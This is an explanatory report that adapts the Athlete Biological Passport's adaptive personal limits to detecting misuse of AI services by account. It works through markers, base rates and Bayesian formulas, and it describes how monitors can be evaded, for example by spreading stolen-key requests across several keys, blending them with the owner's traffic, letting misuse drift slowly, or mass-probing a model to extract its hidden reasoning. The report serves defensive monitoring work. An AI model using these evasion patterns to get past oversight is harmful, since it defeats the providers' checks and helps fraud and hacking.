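# Personal baselines for detecting misuse of AI systems, modelled on the Athlete Biological Passport

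## The Athlete Biological Passport and misuse detection by account

The Athlete Biological Passport is a record of an athlete's blood and urine values over months and years. Anti-doping organisations use it to detect doping without finding a drug. Software compares each new value with the athlete's earlier ones, and experts review the case if the new value is too far from them. Companies that run AI services face a similar problem. A small share of their users want help with fraud, hacking or weapons. Many of these users' requests look harmless one at a time, and the sign of misuse may be a change in what an account does over weeks. Whether the passport's method would work for AI services depends a good deal on why sport adopted it.

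### From finding the drug to watching its effects

International federations began testing urine for drugs in 1966. A laboratory separates the compounds in the sample and identifies them by mass. This works well for drugs the body never makes, such as synthetic stimulants, because their presence alone is enough to establish doping.

Testing for the drug itself works badly when the drug copies what the body makes. Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells, which increases the supply of oxygen to the muscles. Manufactured EPO closely resembles the natural hormone, and manufactured testosterone can be the same molecule as the athlete's own. Finding testosterone in a urine sample does not prove doping, because everyone has some. The number of products also grew, and a laboratory that needs a new test for nearly every one will always be behind. Sottas,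 Robinson and colleagues (2011), in *The Athlete Biological Passport*, counted six licensed versions of manufactured EPO and more than 90 copies on sale in countries with weak drug regulation.

But all these versions of EPO raise haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, which is why athletes take them. Haemoglobin is therefore a marker, a measured quantity that doping tends to change. Sottas and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring markers. First, a drug's effect usually outlasts the drug, so testers have more time to detect it. Second, human biology hardly changes from one decade to the next, so a marker that responds to today's EPO should also respond to versions not yet invented. But a change in haemoglobin is ambiguous, because altitude, illness and changes in blood plasma volume can also cause it.

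### Why one limit for everyone failed

The first doping markers in sport had a single limit for all athletes. The marker for steroids was the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related compound that does not increase when someone takes testosterone. The ratio is typically around 1. In 1983 the International Olympic Committee began to treat anything above 6 as a sign of doping.

Within a few years researchers found people whose ratio was naturally high. Others have a very low ratio because of a gene variant that reduces the testosterone reaching the urine. *Athlete biological passport* (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024) cites a study that found two copies of this variant in 80% of Asian athletes and 6.9% of Caucasian ones. If such an athlete has a natural ratio of 0.2, doping could raise it tenfold to 2, which would still be a third of the limit of 6. The World Anti-Doping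 Agency (WADA), which sports bodies and governments set up in 1999, later used a cut-off of 4. This lower limit would still miss that athlete, and it flags more people whose ratios are naturally high. Lowering a limit that applies to everyone can catch more doping only by increasing the risk of false positives, and raising it has the opposite effect.

Blood limits had the same problem. In the mid-1990s some federations set limits on haemoglobin and on haematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells take up, and temporarily barred athletes above them from competing. Dragčević and colleagues give the haemoglobin limits as 175 grams per litre for men and 150 for women, and the haematocrit limits as 50% and 47%. About 10.4% of elite male rowers, and 3.9% of men who are not athletes, have a natural haematocrit above 51%, so a rule meant to stop EPO use would have barred about one clean male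 rower in ten. A man with a natural haemoglobin of 140 could raise it by 35 grams per litre without exceeding the limit, and dopers learned to adjust their doses to stay within it.

The passport replaces the common limit with a personal limit, beyond which an athlete's next reading raises an alert. Sottas and colleagues show how this limit changed over nine tests of one elite cyclist. At first, with no earlier readings from the cyclist, the software accepted any haemoglobin value between 124 and 172 grams per litre. By the end, the range had narrowed to 121–150, so a reading of 160 would have raised an alert at the last test but not at the first. The cyclist's profile contained many abnormal values, and the cyclist was later convicted of using a variant of EPO. The case was chosen to illustrate the method, so it does not show how often the method succeeds.

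The range can shrink because people differ from one another more than one person differs from month to month. Personal limits help only where this between-person variation is clearly larger than the within-person variation. Sottas and colleagues write that this is true of most medical markers. It is less true of steroids in women's urine, where natural levels are low and change with the menstrual cycle and hormonal contraceptives. According to *Variation of the steroid profile in relation to training in women* (2026), this widens the personal limits and makes the passport less useful for female athletes.

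A personal limit also fails if the drug doesn't change the marker. BALCO, the Californian company at the centre of a steroid scandal, supplied athletes with a product that combined testosterone with epitestosterone, which left the ratio of the two unchanged. A personal limit on that ratio would have missed the product, as the fixed limit did. The remedy was to track other ratios as well.

### The passport's history and parts

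Scientists proposed the word "passport" in the early 2000s for a running record of an athlete's blood values, and WADA took up the idea in 2002. In 2006, Spanish police found steroids, EPO and bags of stored blood in an investigation known as Operación Puerto. Dragčević and colleagues say the case turned attention to indirect methods because it revealed how much the direct tests had missed. The International Cycling Union became the first federation to use the passport in 2008. WADA published operating guidelines in 2009, and by 2011 cycling had punished several riders based on their blood profiles alone.

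That first version covered only blood doping. WADA added a steroidal module in 2014. In 2023 it published guidelines that extended this module from urine to blood and introduced an endocrine module for growth hormone. Both changes were for use from the end of August.

| Module | In use since | Sample | What it is meant to detect | Examples of markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haematological | 2008 (cycling), 2009 (WADA guidelines) | Blood | EPO, blood transfusions | Haemoglobin; share of newly made red cells |
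| Steroidal | 2014 (urine), 2023 (blood) | Urine and blood | Testosterone and other steroids; swapped samples | Testosterone/epitestosterone and further ratios |
| Endocrine | 2023 | Blood | Growth hormone | Two blood proteins that rise with growth hormone |

In every module, a calculation called the adaptive model starts from population values and moves towards the athlete's own as readings accumulate. An expert panel then reviews any results the software flags.

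Recent changes to the passport rules affect how samples are taken and how records are kept. Exercise shifts fluid in and out of the blood, temporarily changing haemoglobin, so athletes used to wait two hours after training before giving a passport sample. Since 1 April 2026 they have had to wait 60 minutes, after which WADA considers the values stable enough, according to Sport Resolutions (2026). Athletes must also now report time at altitude over the previous four weeks, up from two, according to WADA's *Summary of Major Changes from the 2023 ISTI to the 2026 ISTI*. A new edition of the World Anti-Doping Code takes effect on 1 January 2027. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* explains that the testing standard will then gather the passport's mandatory rules in one article. Every organisation that runs a passport programme must use a specialist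 unit approved by WADA, and those involved should make sure that each athlete has only one identification number. If an athlete's history is split between two numbers, each record is shorter and its limits are looser.

### Accounts, requests and misuse classifiers

An account is the identity under which a person or organisation uses an AI service. A request is one message or task that the account sends to the model, together with the model's reply. Most services run misuse classifiers on these requests. A classifier is a smaller automated system that scores how likely the text of a message, task or reply is to break the rules, and the service acts when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the possible actions, which range from adding instructions that steer the reply, to stopping the reply in a narrow set of cases, to measures against the whole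 account when violations form a pattern.

A classifier of this kind has the same strengths and weakness as the old drug test. It does well on material that has no innocent version, but a malicious request can be worded exactly like an innocent one, much as injected testosterone can match the natural kind. In February 2025 Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, gave the example of a user who asks the model to click a button on a website. That user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with thousands of false clicks. The click alone can't show which, so it has to be judged alongside the user's other requests.

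Their remedy at Anthropic was to have a language model summarise each interaction, then summarise hundreds of those summaries, usually all from one user, into a report on what the user was doing. Staff review the reports that look worrying and check them against the original requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, likewise argue for defences that consider a user's past requests together, since a harmful task can be split into pieces that each look benign. Most of the real operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are campaigns with many steps and victims, and hardly any would fit in one prompt.

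Judging an account requires keeping some information about its past, and companies have begun to change their data rules accordingly. For its most capable models, Anthropic has stopped allowing immediate deletion of business customers' data and now keeps it for 30 days. The company says it did this because the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many tasks, sessions and accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (September 2026). OpenAI is testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions without retaining the customer's data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) also reports that the company now handles context across conversations better and treats accounts differently if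 it rates them as higher risk.

None of this is yet a passport, which would compare an account's requests with the same account's past use. A monitor that reads a user's requests together still compares them with a general idea of harmful use that is the same for everybody.

### Baselines, flags and errors in one example

Suppose an AI service has 10,000 accounts, and its marker is the share of an account's weekly requests that a classifier scores as suspicious. A student's account is usually at about 2% and varies between 1% and 3%. The account of a security firm, which tests its clients' networks for weaknesses, is usually at about 30% and varies between 25% and 35%. Each account's usual level and range are its baseline. A common limit of 10% would flag the firm every week and miss a rise from 2% to 9% in the student's account. Personal limits of, say, 4% for the student and 37% for the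 firm would flag that rise but not the firm's usual activity. A flag means only that a reading is unusual for that account, and the student may have enrolled in a course on computer security.

Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 accounts are misusing the service, a base rate of 0.1%. If the limits flag 8 of those 10, their sensitivity is 80%. If they leave 99% of the innocent accounts unflagged, their specificity is 99%. They still flag about 100 of the 9,990 innocent accounts, so the reviewers receive about 108 flags, of which 8 are right.

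So many of the flags are wrong mainly because misuse is rare. With the same limits and 1,000 misusers among the 10,000 accounts, about 800 of 890 flags would be right. Test sets contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so published results can make a monitor's flags look more reliable than they would be in use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) makes this point, and for that reason reports the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches while it flags fewer than 10% of harmless ones. That is a fair way to compare monitors, but a 10% rate of false flags would be unworkable for the invented service because it would flag 999 innocent accounts.

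This problem is worse at the scale of AI systems. In 2011 the blood passport covered several thousand athletes worldwide, few enough for experts to review unusual profiles individually. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, for several kinds of violations.

### Can an account be its own reference?

Computer security already judges accounts by their own past. Some systems learn what is normal for each employee, device or program, and react when a person uses a machine they have never used or works at an hour when they almost never work. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes this as the only way to detect an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid passwords. The same reasoning applies to EPO, where the substance looks genuine and only a departure from the athlete's usual values reveals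 its use.

*You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) reports a small test in online games that compared each player's last 5 matches with the 20 before them to find accounts that someone else may have taken over. The threshold flagged 15 of 100 accounts. It caught 8 of 10 accounts with a known change of behaviour, and the two it missed had changed more mildly. With only ten such accounts, this is weak evidence that the approach is sensitive. Its specificity is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 15 flagged accounts had done anything wrong.

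It is doubtful whether a user's behaviour on an AI service is steady and distinctive enough to serve as a baseline, as an athlete's blood values do. An account's requests may change completely when the user starts a new project or the service releases a new model, while a new job would not change an athlete's haemoglobin nearly as much. The service also takes its measurements whenever the user types, whereas doping testers can ask about altitude and have the athlete sit still before drawing blood. If an account misuses the service from its first day, its baseline will include that misuse, and the service will have only the starting values from the wider population to compare it with. Several people may also share an account, and one person may open several, so a baseline may not correspond to one person as an athlete's blood profile does.

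## Choosing what to measure

A personal baseline is worth computing only if the marker meets three conditions. First, the marker must vary more between people than it does within one person over time, because otherwise a personal limit is hardly tighter than a common one. Second, it must stay fairly steady in people who aren't cheating, or innocent changes will cause most of the flags. Third, people must not be able to gain much by cheating without changing the marker. None of the main markers used in sport meets all three conditions easily, and most of the signals an AI service could collect probably do worse.

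### Blood and urine markers

Medical laboratories measure how much people differ with the index of individuality, which is the variation within a person divided by the variation between people. *Evaluation of Biological Variation of Different Clinical Laboratory Analytes in the Blood* reports that blood sugar in healthy adults in Bangladesh varied by 5.1% within a person and 10.7% between people, an index of about 0.5. When the index is 0.6 or lower, the study advises comparing a result with the person's own earlier results rather than with a population range. People also differ in how much they vary, as *Physiological Rhythms and Biological Variation of Biomolecules* points out, so a baseline needs to include each person's spread as well as their usual level.

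The blood passport has two primary markers. One is haemoglobin. The other is the OFF-score, which combines haemoglobin with reticulocytes, the young red cells that the bone marrow has just released:

OFF-score = haemoglobin in g/L − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

Suppose a cyclist usually has a haemoglobin of 142 and 1.2% reticulocytes, which gives an OFF-score of about 76. The cyclist takes EPO for some weeks and then stops. The body has more red cells than it needs and makes fewer new ones, so haemoglobin might be 155 and reticulocytes 0.5%, which gives a score of about 113. A haemoglobin of 155 might pass as a high but natural value, but a jump of nearly 40 points in the OFF-score would be very hard to explain.

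The score works less well while the athlete is still taking EPO, because haemoglobin and reticulocytes then rise together. With a haemoglobin of 155 and 1.8% reticulocytes, the score is about 75, almost the same as before. This is one reason to keep haemoglobin as a separate marker. The reticulocyte percentage is a secondary marker, which *Altitude and Erythropoietin* defines as one that supports the evidence from the primary markers.

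*The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* (Astolfi, Crettaz von Roten and colleagues, 2021) reports on monthly blood samples taken from ten elite male cyclists for a year. Its figures for each rider allow a rough calculation of the index, using the standard deviation as the measure of spread.

| Marker | Average spread within a rider | Spread between riders' averages | Index (approximate) |
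|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin (g/L) | 5.4 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| Reticulocytes (%) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| OFF-score | 6.5 | 10.0 | 0.65 |
| Total haemoglobin in the body (g) | 31 | 88 | 0.35 |

In this small sample of ten riders from one sport, haemoglobin was less individual than one might expect of the passport's best-known marker. Personal limits still help, because they are narrower than limits set for a whole group. *Basal Values of Biochemical and Hematological Parameters in Elite Athletes* (Díaz Martínez, Alcaide Martín and González-Gross, 2022) found that the middle 95% of haemoglobin readings from elite men in Spain ran from 135 to 170 g/L, a range of 35 g/L. For a single rider with a spread of 5.4 g/L, the middle 95% would cover about 21 g/L.

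Haemoglobin readings are unsteady because laboratories measure haemoglobin as a concentration. If the plasma, the liquid part of the blood, increases, the concentration falls even though the body has lost no haemoglobin. Astolfi and colleagues found that harder training in the five days before a sample was associated with lower readings. One rider's reading fell by 17.6% between December and June, while plasma volume rose a lot and total haemoglobin did not fall. Racing has a similar effect. *Comparison of the Hematological Profile of Elite Road Cyclists* reports a drop of about 8.5% partway through ten-day stage races. Reticulocytes can also change without doping, and in one rider they rose sharply after 27 days at altitude in Peru.

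Even so, none of the 120 samples in the year-long study fell outside the rider's personal limits. This suggests that false flags are rare, but it also means the limits are wide enough to allow some large changes, so a rider could take small doses of a drug without being flagged.

The total amount of haemoglobin in the body would be a much better marker. It is far more individual, it did not change significantly over the year, and it is closer to what blood doping is meant to raise. But measuring it requires the athlete to breathe carbon monoxide, which Astolfi and colleagues rule out in doping control for technical and ethical reasons. The passport therefore relies on a weaker marker that testers can measure in practice.

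The testosterone/epitestosterone ratio has a different weakness, which is that an athlete can gain from doping without changing it, even if their ratio is both distinctive and steady. People differ in the ratio largely because of the gene variant that keeps testosterone out of the urine. *The Impact of Genetics and Hormonal Contraceptives on the Steroid Profile* notes that people with two copies may not reach the common limit of 4 even after taking testosterone. A personal limit helps with such athletes, but only if the ratio changes. A dose changes it less when little of the testosterone reaches the urine, and BALCO's mixture of testosterone and epitestosterone did not change it at all.

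### How much one user varies

Even basic measurements are scarce for AI accounts. Two studies from 2026 followed individual users over time, and both found that people tend to stick to their habits.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users of a free chatbot. They separated how a user phrased a request from what the user wanted done, and measured how different two phrasings were on a scale where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.08–0.11 between one user's consecutive conversations and about 0.156 between different users. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.5–0.7, which is similar to the ratios for the blood markers, although the two calculations aren't equivalent.

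Users' phrasing settled within about five conversations, but their tasks kept changing. According to the study's fitted curves, a long-term user had made about 14 kinds of request after 20 conversations but had used only three or four kinds of phrasing. This is awkward for misuse detection because phrasing has little to do with whether a request is harmful, and the task matters much more. Phrasing could still show that a different person is using the account.

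In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Users' messages became only 6–10% more complex over their time on the service. Differences between light and heavy users were present from the start and were about ten times larger than these changes within individuals. They also warn that the chatbot logs behind the other study contain unusually many heavy users and considerable automated traffic, and that an IP address is an imprecise way to identify a person. The agreement between the two studies is somewhat reassuring because their users were so different.

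These results suggest that accounts are distinctive enough for baselines, but setting a personal limit also requires knowing how much one account ordinarily varies from week to week, the equivalent of the riders' 5.4 g/L. The results don't show this variation because Hicke and Tomlinson averaged over long stretches of each user's history and then over many users. If half the users doubled their activity and the other half halved theirs, the average could stay fairly stable. There seem to be no published figures for the weekly variation in an account's harm scores, refusals or volume, but a provider could calculate them from its own logs.

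In the Copilot data, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of all tasks in six months, mainly because newcomers had different habits from earlier users. The population values used as a starting point for new accounts may therefore be out of date within months, whereas in sport, haemoglobin values from 2011 are still usable today.

### Signals an AI service could use

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists the signs that gave away one kind of misuse, the bulk copying of its model's outputs to train a rival model. These were very high volume, a narrow focus on a few abilities, and repeated use of the same prompt structure. To detect such copying, the company uses classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting" and tools that look for coordination between accounts, and it checks internet addresses and other technical details of requests. It describes comparing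 an account's activity with normal use in general, not with the account's own past.

Harm scores on individual requests are the most obvious marker, and producing them has recently come to require less computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a detector that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The detector is a small program that turns Beam's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each word or part of a word, into a running harm score. Most monitors instead use a second language model to read the text, which is slow and takes a lot of computation. With 64 simultaneous users, the detector ran on one extra processor and reduced the system's output by only 0.6%.

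Alfano and colleagues trained the detector on over a million labelled chunks of conversation, where a chunk is one request, action or explanation. They set the thresholds of the detector and a text monitor so that each flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the detector caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and the text monitor caught 72.7%. This large gap applies to long sessions in which the model carries out hacking tasks. On isolated requests, text monitors did better when the threshold allowed few false flags. The detector covers no misuse other than hacking, and a language model supplied the labels treated as correct.

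The rate of false flags depended heavily on the type of work. With the threshold unchanged, the detector flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations in the main test, many of which were about security, but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. So honest accounts probably differ a lot in their usual harm scores, and personal baselines help when accounts differ in this way. A service would need to store low scores as well as flags, because a baseline consists of ordinary readings.

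When the company updates its classifier, every account's harm scores may shift at once, a problem that blood values mostly avoid. Astolfi and colleagues repeated each haemoglobin measurement until two results agreed to within 1 g/L. To keep a baseline comparable, an AI service would have to rescore some old requests with the new classifier, which it can do only if it has kept them.

Harmful projects also don't always raise the score. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, in work that could lead to either medicines or weapons. The biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because its purpose is to stop novices from making known weapons. A baseline built on that classifier's scores would probably have stayed flat.

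Refusals are easy to count but unreliable as a marker, because a misuser whose requests succeed may have very few. The same report describes an AI company that sent over twelve thousand test requests, each trying a different technique to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude refused the vast majority, and the company then used the techniques that had worked in a larger campaign. In such a case, refusals would peak early and fall just as the serious misuse began. In another case, a network of dating apps used Claude to play invented people, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Claude stayed in character in practically all the exchanges that investigators sampled, so the refusal rate would have been almost no help in detecting the misuse.

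High volume is harder to avoid for someone who wants to copy a model, because the copied responses are only useful in large numbers. But volume can also change sharply in innocent use. A business that launches a new product may send a hundred times as many requests the next day. The copier can also divide the requests among many accounts. Anthropic attributes over 400,000 requests in 20 days, sent from over 1,500 accounts, to the Chinese company Xiaomi, or roughly 13 requests per account per day.

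Narrow topics and repeated prompt structure are good signs of automation, but automation is usually innocent. Hicke and Tomlinson found many identical templates in public chatbot logs, for jobs such as translation. They also found that Copilot users tried 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject over time. An ordinary account therefore tends to narrow with age, as does an account that has started copying.

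Tool use means the actions a model takes outside the conversation, such as running commands, searching files or scanning a network. It deserves more attention than it gets because a person who wants the model to carry out an attack can't do without it, though someone who only wants advice may never need it. In most of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report, the model carried out or coordinated the operation itself. The weakness, again, is that a person's tool use can change for innocent reasons. A programmer who switches from chatting to an automated coding assistant will go from no commands to thousands. The kinds of tools and targets would probably be a better marker than the number of actions.

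### Which misuse would stand out from an account's past

A baseline is most likely to detect misuse when somebody steals an account or an API key, the secret code that lets a program use the service at the owner's expense. The new activity then comes from a different person than the one who built up the history. In one case from Anthropic's September report, criminals thought to be linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took several companies' keys while breaking into their systems. They used one key for about three weeks. During that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service, continued an attack on a nonprofit and worked on a website for selling stolen card details.

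Anthropic gives no figures for the owner's normal traffic, so we can only infer whether a baseline would have shown this. Suppose the owner's software sends 10,000 requests a week, of which a classifier scores 1% as suspicious, and the thief adds 500, of which 60% are suspicious. The suspicious share rises from 1% to 3.8%, which would probably exceed a personal limit. But if the owner sends 200,000 requests a week, the same theft raises the share only to about 1.1%, and nobody would notice.

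Software tends to send requests in a few fixed formats, so a much better marker could be the number of requests that fit none of the owner's usual ones. If that number is normally close to zero, the thief's 500 requests would stand out whether the owner sends 10,000 or 200,000. This would fail if the owner's customers write their own prompts, or if the owner is a security firm whose normal work looks like the thief's. In another of Anthropic's cases, a hacker used stolen keys for a month and spread the requests over several of them, mixed with the owners' traffic. Spreading requests this way would make the change on each key smaller.

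The frequency of readings also matters. Weekly readings might have cut the misuse from three weeks to one, but one of the group's break-ins went from first access to bulk data theft in only hours. For stolen keys, daily or even hourly readings would be worth the extra false flags.

A user who turns to misuse gradually is harder to catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a beginner whose simple scripts grew, with Claude's help, into a program for producing malware that security software would miss. It isn't clear whether the early requests were innocent. Comparing the last month with the first would probably show the change, but comparing each week with the one before might not, because a baseline that keeps updating can adjust to a slow change.

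Bulk copying would stand out if an established customer suddenly began it, but the copiers in Anthropic's reports mostly used fraudulent accounts, which had no honest history to compare against. A sudden change can also be ambiguous, because honest customers switch to new models too. When Anthropic released a new model, the Chinese company MiniMax moved nearly half of its copying traffic to it within 24 hours. Zhu and colleagues found that users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their phrasing again.

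An account opened for misuse also has no honest past. In one of the September cases, somebody created an account with a random email address shortly before using it to resell access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer drafted an application for funding to study poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A baseline for this account would have mixed the behaviour of all these customers. The useful evidence was that the account's logins came through intermediary servers it shared with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned.

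A baseline is worst at detecting a single dangerous request. In an account that makes 500 requests a week, one request changes the suspicious share by only 0.2 percentage points, and the harm may be done before that week's share is calculated. The poxvirus application took about an hour. The service therefore has to judge such a request on its own, either by applying the same limit to everyone or by checking more strictly who may ask.

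## Computing a personal limit

A personal limit has to exist before an athlete or an account has any history, and it should improve with each reading. The adaptive model meets both requirements by starting with population values and moving towards the person's own as readings accumulate. The model comes from *Bayesian detection of abnormal values in longitudinal biomarkers* (2007), which applied it to the testosterone/epitestosterone ratio. If its assumptions hold, the model flags the same share of innocent readings at every stage, so a newcomer runs no greater risk of a false flag than an athlete with ten years of tests. A longer history makes doping easier to detect.

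### The simple form of the model

The simplest version needs three numbers from earlier research. M is the marker's average in the population. T is the between-person standard deviation, which measures how far people's own averages lie from M. S is the within-person standard deviation, which measures how far one person's readings lie from that person's own average.

Before the first test, the best estimate of an athlete's average is M, with a variance of T². The reading adds a variance of S². The two sources of variation are independent, so their variances add, and a first reading varies around M with a variance of T² + S².

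After n readings there are two estimates of the athlete's average. One is still M, with variance T². The other is the average of the readings so far, whose variance is only S²/n because the ups and downs of separate readings partly cancel. The model combines the two and weights each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

personal mean = (M/T² + n × average of readings/S²) ÷ (1/T² + n/S²)

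The combined estimate is more precise than either part, and its variance is

V = 1 ÷ (1/T² + n/S²)

The next reading can differ from the personal mean because the estimate is slightly wrong (V) or because readings always vary (S²). The limits allow for both:

limits = personal mean ± z × √(V + S²)

The value of z sets how often an innocent reading falls outside the limits. With z = 2.58, 1% of innocent readings fall outside, half above and half below. If there is only an upper limit, z = 3.09 leaves 0.1% of innocent readings above it. Roshan, Ferguson and colleagues derive the same formulas for medical patients in *A comparison of methods to generate adaptive reference ranges in longitudinal monitoring* (2021).

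These formulas give the population average the same weight as S²/T² readings from the person. S/T is the index of individuality. For a marker with an index of 0.6, the average counts as about a third of a reading, so the person's own history outweighs it from the first reading. For a marker with an index of 2, the average counts as four readings.

The index also determines how far the range can narrow, since the final width is S/√(T² + S²) times the starting width. For haemoglobin, with an index of about 0.8 in the ten cyclists Astolfi and colleagues followed, the range could shrink to 62% of its starting width. For the total haemoglobin in the body, with an index of 0.35, it could shrink to 33%. For a marker with an index of 2, it could shrink only to 89%, and keeping a history would hardly be worth the effort.

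### Haemoglobin over nine tests

Suppose that athletes average 150 g/L (M), that individual athletes' averages have a standard deviation of 8 g/L (T), and that a single athlete's readings have a standard deviation of 5 g/L (S). One athlete's readings average 136 g/L.

| Readings so far | Personal mean | V | Accepted range for the next reading (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 64 | 126–174 |
| 1 | 139.9 | 18.0 | 123–157 |
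| 3 | 137.6 | 7.4 | 123–152 |
| 9 | 136.6 | 2.7 | 123–150 |
| Very many | 136 | 0 | 123–149 |

The first reading lowers the upper limit by 17 g/L, and the next eight together lower it by only 7 g/L. Even an unlimited history would leave a range of 26 g/L, because an athlete's readings vary around their average no matter how well the software estimates it. Only a steadier marker or a lower z would narrow the range further.

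The result is similar to the convicted cyclist's passport in Sottas and colleagues, where the range narrowed from 124–172 to 121–150. The invented values above were chosen to resemble that case, so the match doesn't prove the formula is right. It does show that a few lines of arithmetic can narrow the range about as much as the real software does.

### A weekly score for an AI account

For an AI account, let the marker again be the weekly percentage of suspicious requests, called the misuse score. Suppose M is 10, T is 4 and S is 2. A service has little reason to investigate a low score, so only the upper limit matters, with z = 3.09.

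| History | Personal mean | Upper limit (99.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| New account | 10 | 23.8 |
| Ten weeks averaging 6 | 6.1 | 12.6 |
| Ten weeks averaging 16 | 15.9 | 22.3 |

A score of 20 would raise a flag on the second account but not on the other two. After ten weeks an account's own history has 98% of the weight, so an account whose past scores are ten points higher has a limit almost ten points higher.

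If the account with high past scores belongs to a security firm, the personal limit is working as intended. But if it belongs to a fraudster who has been active for ten weeks, past misuse has raised the limit and allows more misuse. The formula uses only the scores, so it gives the same limit in both cases. An account that averages more than about 17.5 for ten weeks ends up with a higher limit than a new account. At an average of 20, its limit is 26.2.

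A service could cap every personal limit at, say, 25. But it would then have to do a one-time review of each honest security firm that usually scores higher and exempt it by hand.

### Estimating each person's spread

The simple form uses the same S for everyone, but some people's readings vary more than others'. The real model estimates each person's spread as well as their mean. *Bayesian Computation of Copula-based Multivariate Models with an Application to Doping Detection* (Masillo, Vyltanioti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the model's assumptions. An athlete's readings follow a normal distribution around the athlete's own mean. Across the population, these means follow another normal distribution, and the spreads follow a log-normal distribution, which allows no negative values and has a long upper tail. No short formula gives the resulting limits, so the software averages the predictions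 from many combinations of mean and spread, weighting each combination by how well it fits the readings so far.

Using an athlete's own spread instead of the common one can change the accepted range considerably. For an unusually steady athlete with a spread of 3 and nine readings that average 136, the common spread of 5 gives an accepted range of 123–150. The athlete's own spread gives 128–144, so a reading of 148 would be flagged instead of passing. Roshan and colleagues warn of this loss of sensitivity when one spread is used for everybody. For an athlete with a spread of 8, the common spread would flag too many clean readings, about 11% when the intended rate is 1%.

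Estimating the mean and spread from the athlete's own readings alone works badly at first, because a few readings give a very poor estimate of spread. With three readings that average 136 g/L and have a standard deviation of 5, the correct 99% range would be 79–193 g/L, and hardly any athlete would ever have a reading outside it. With nine readings and the same average and standard deviation, the range would be 118–154 g/L, still wider than the adaptive model's. Starting values from the population make the passport usable in its first year or two, when most athletes have only a handful of tests.

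A drawback of estimating the spread is that an erratic past widens the allowed range. If the AI account that averages 6 had a weekly spread of 4 instead of 2, its upper limit would be 19.3 instead of 12.6. The convicted cyclist's profile contained many abnormal readings, which may be why the final range was 29 g/L wide, slightly wider than the simple formula gives.

Roshan and colleagues found the full calculation too slow for data that arrive continuously, such as glucose sensor readings. Their faster approximation stores only three numbers per person: how many readings there are, their average, and the average of their squares. This would suit an AI service with millions of accounts and might please customers who don't want the service to keep their messages. But a service that kept only these three numbers could not rescore old requests after a classifier update.

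### Skewed markers

Many markers can't fall below zero and sometimes rise very high, so a normal distribution, which is symmetrical and extends below zero, fits them poorly. The usual remedy is to apply the model to the logarithm of the marker. Eleftheriou, Piper and colleagues (2025) do this for urinary steroids in *A multivariate Bayesian learning approach for improved detection of doping in athletes*.

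A personal limit computed on a logarithmic scale is a multiple of the account's usual level. If an account's score typically varies by about a quarter of its level (a standard deviation of 0.25 in natural logarithms), the 99.9% limit is about 2.2 times the usual level once the history is long. A student whose account is usually at 2% gets a limit of 4.3%, while a security firm that is usually at 30% gets 65%. This may describe the normal variation of both accounts quite well, but it sets a much higher limit for the firm than the simple form would.

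Scores of zero are also a problem, because zero has no logarithm and many honest users will have weeks without a suspicious request. Eleftheriou and colleagues had a similar problem with steroid levels too low to measure, and replaced them with fixed minimum values. For requests, it would probably be better to model the number of suspicious requests directly, as a count.

Transforming the readings may not make them normally distributed. Berthelot, Gelein and colleagues (2025), in *Z-scores-based methods and their application to biological monitoring*, tried roots, logarithms and several other transformations on blood markers from 3,936 footballers and 1,683 cyclists. For nearly every marker, the readings still failed a test of normality after the best transformation, partly because some of them were truly abnormal. The best transformation for haemoglobin also differed between the two sports.

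The shape of a marker's distribution matters most for strict limits, which depend on its tails. If a marker has the same spread as a normally distributed one but moderately heavier tails (a Student distribution with five degrees of freedom), a limit meant to flag 0.1% of innocent readings flags about 0.5%. A service should therefore count how many ordinary readings its limits flag rather than infer the rate from z.

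### Adjusting for sex, age and other groups

The starting values needn't be the same for everybody. Dragčević and colleagues list sex, three age groups, ethnic origin, type of sport and altitude among the factors in the blood passport's model. In data on 23 Italian athletes, Masillo and colleagues estimated that haemoglobin was about 15 g/L higher in men than in women of the same age. Once their model included sex and age, the spread of the readings fell from about 12 g/L to just under 10. A group average mostly helps athletes with few tests, because its influence fades as readings accumulate.

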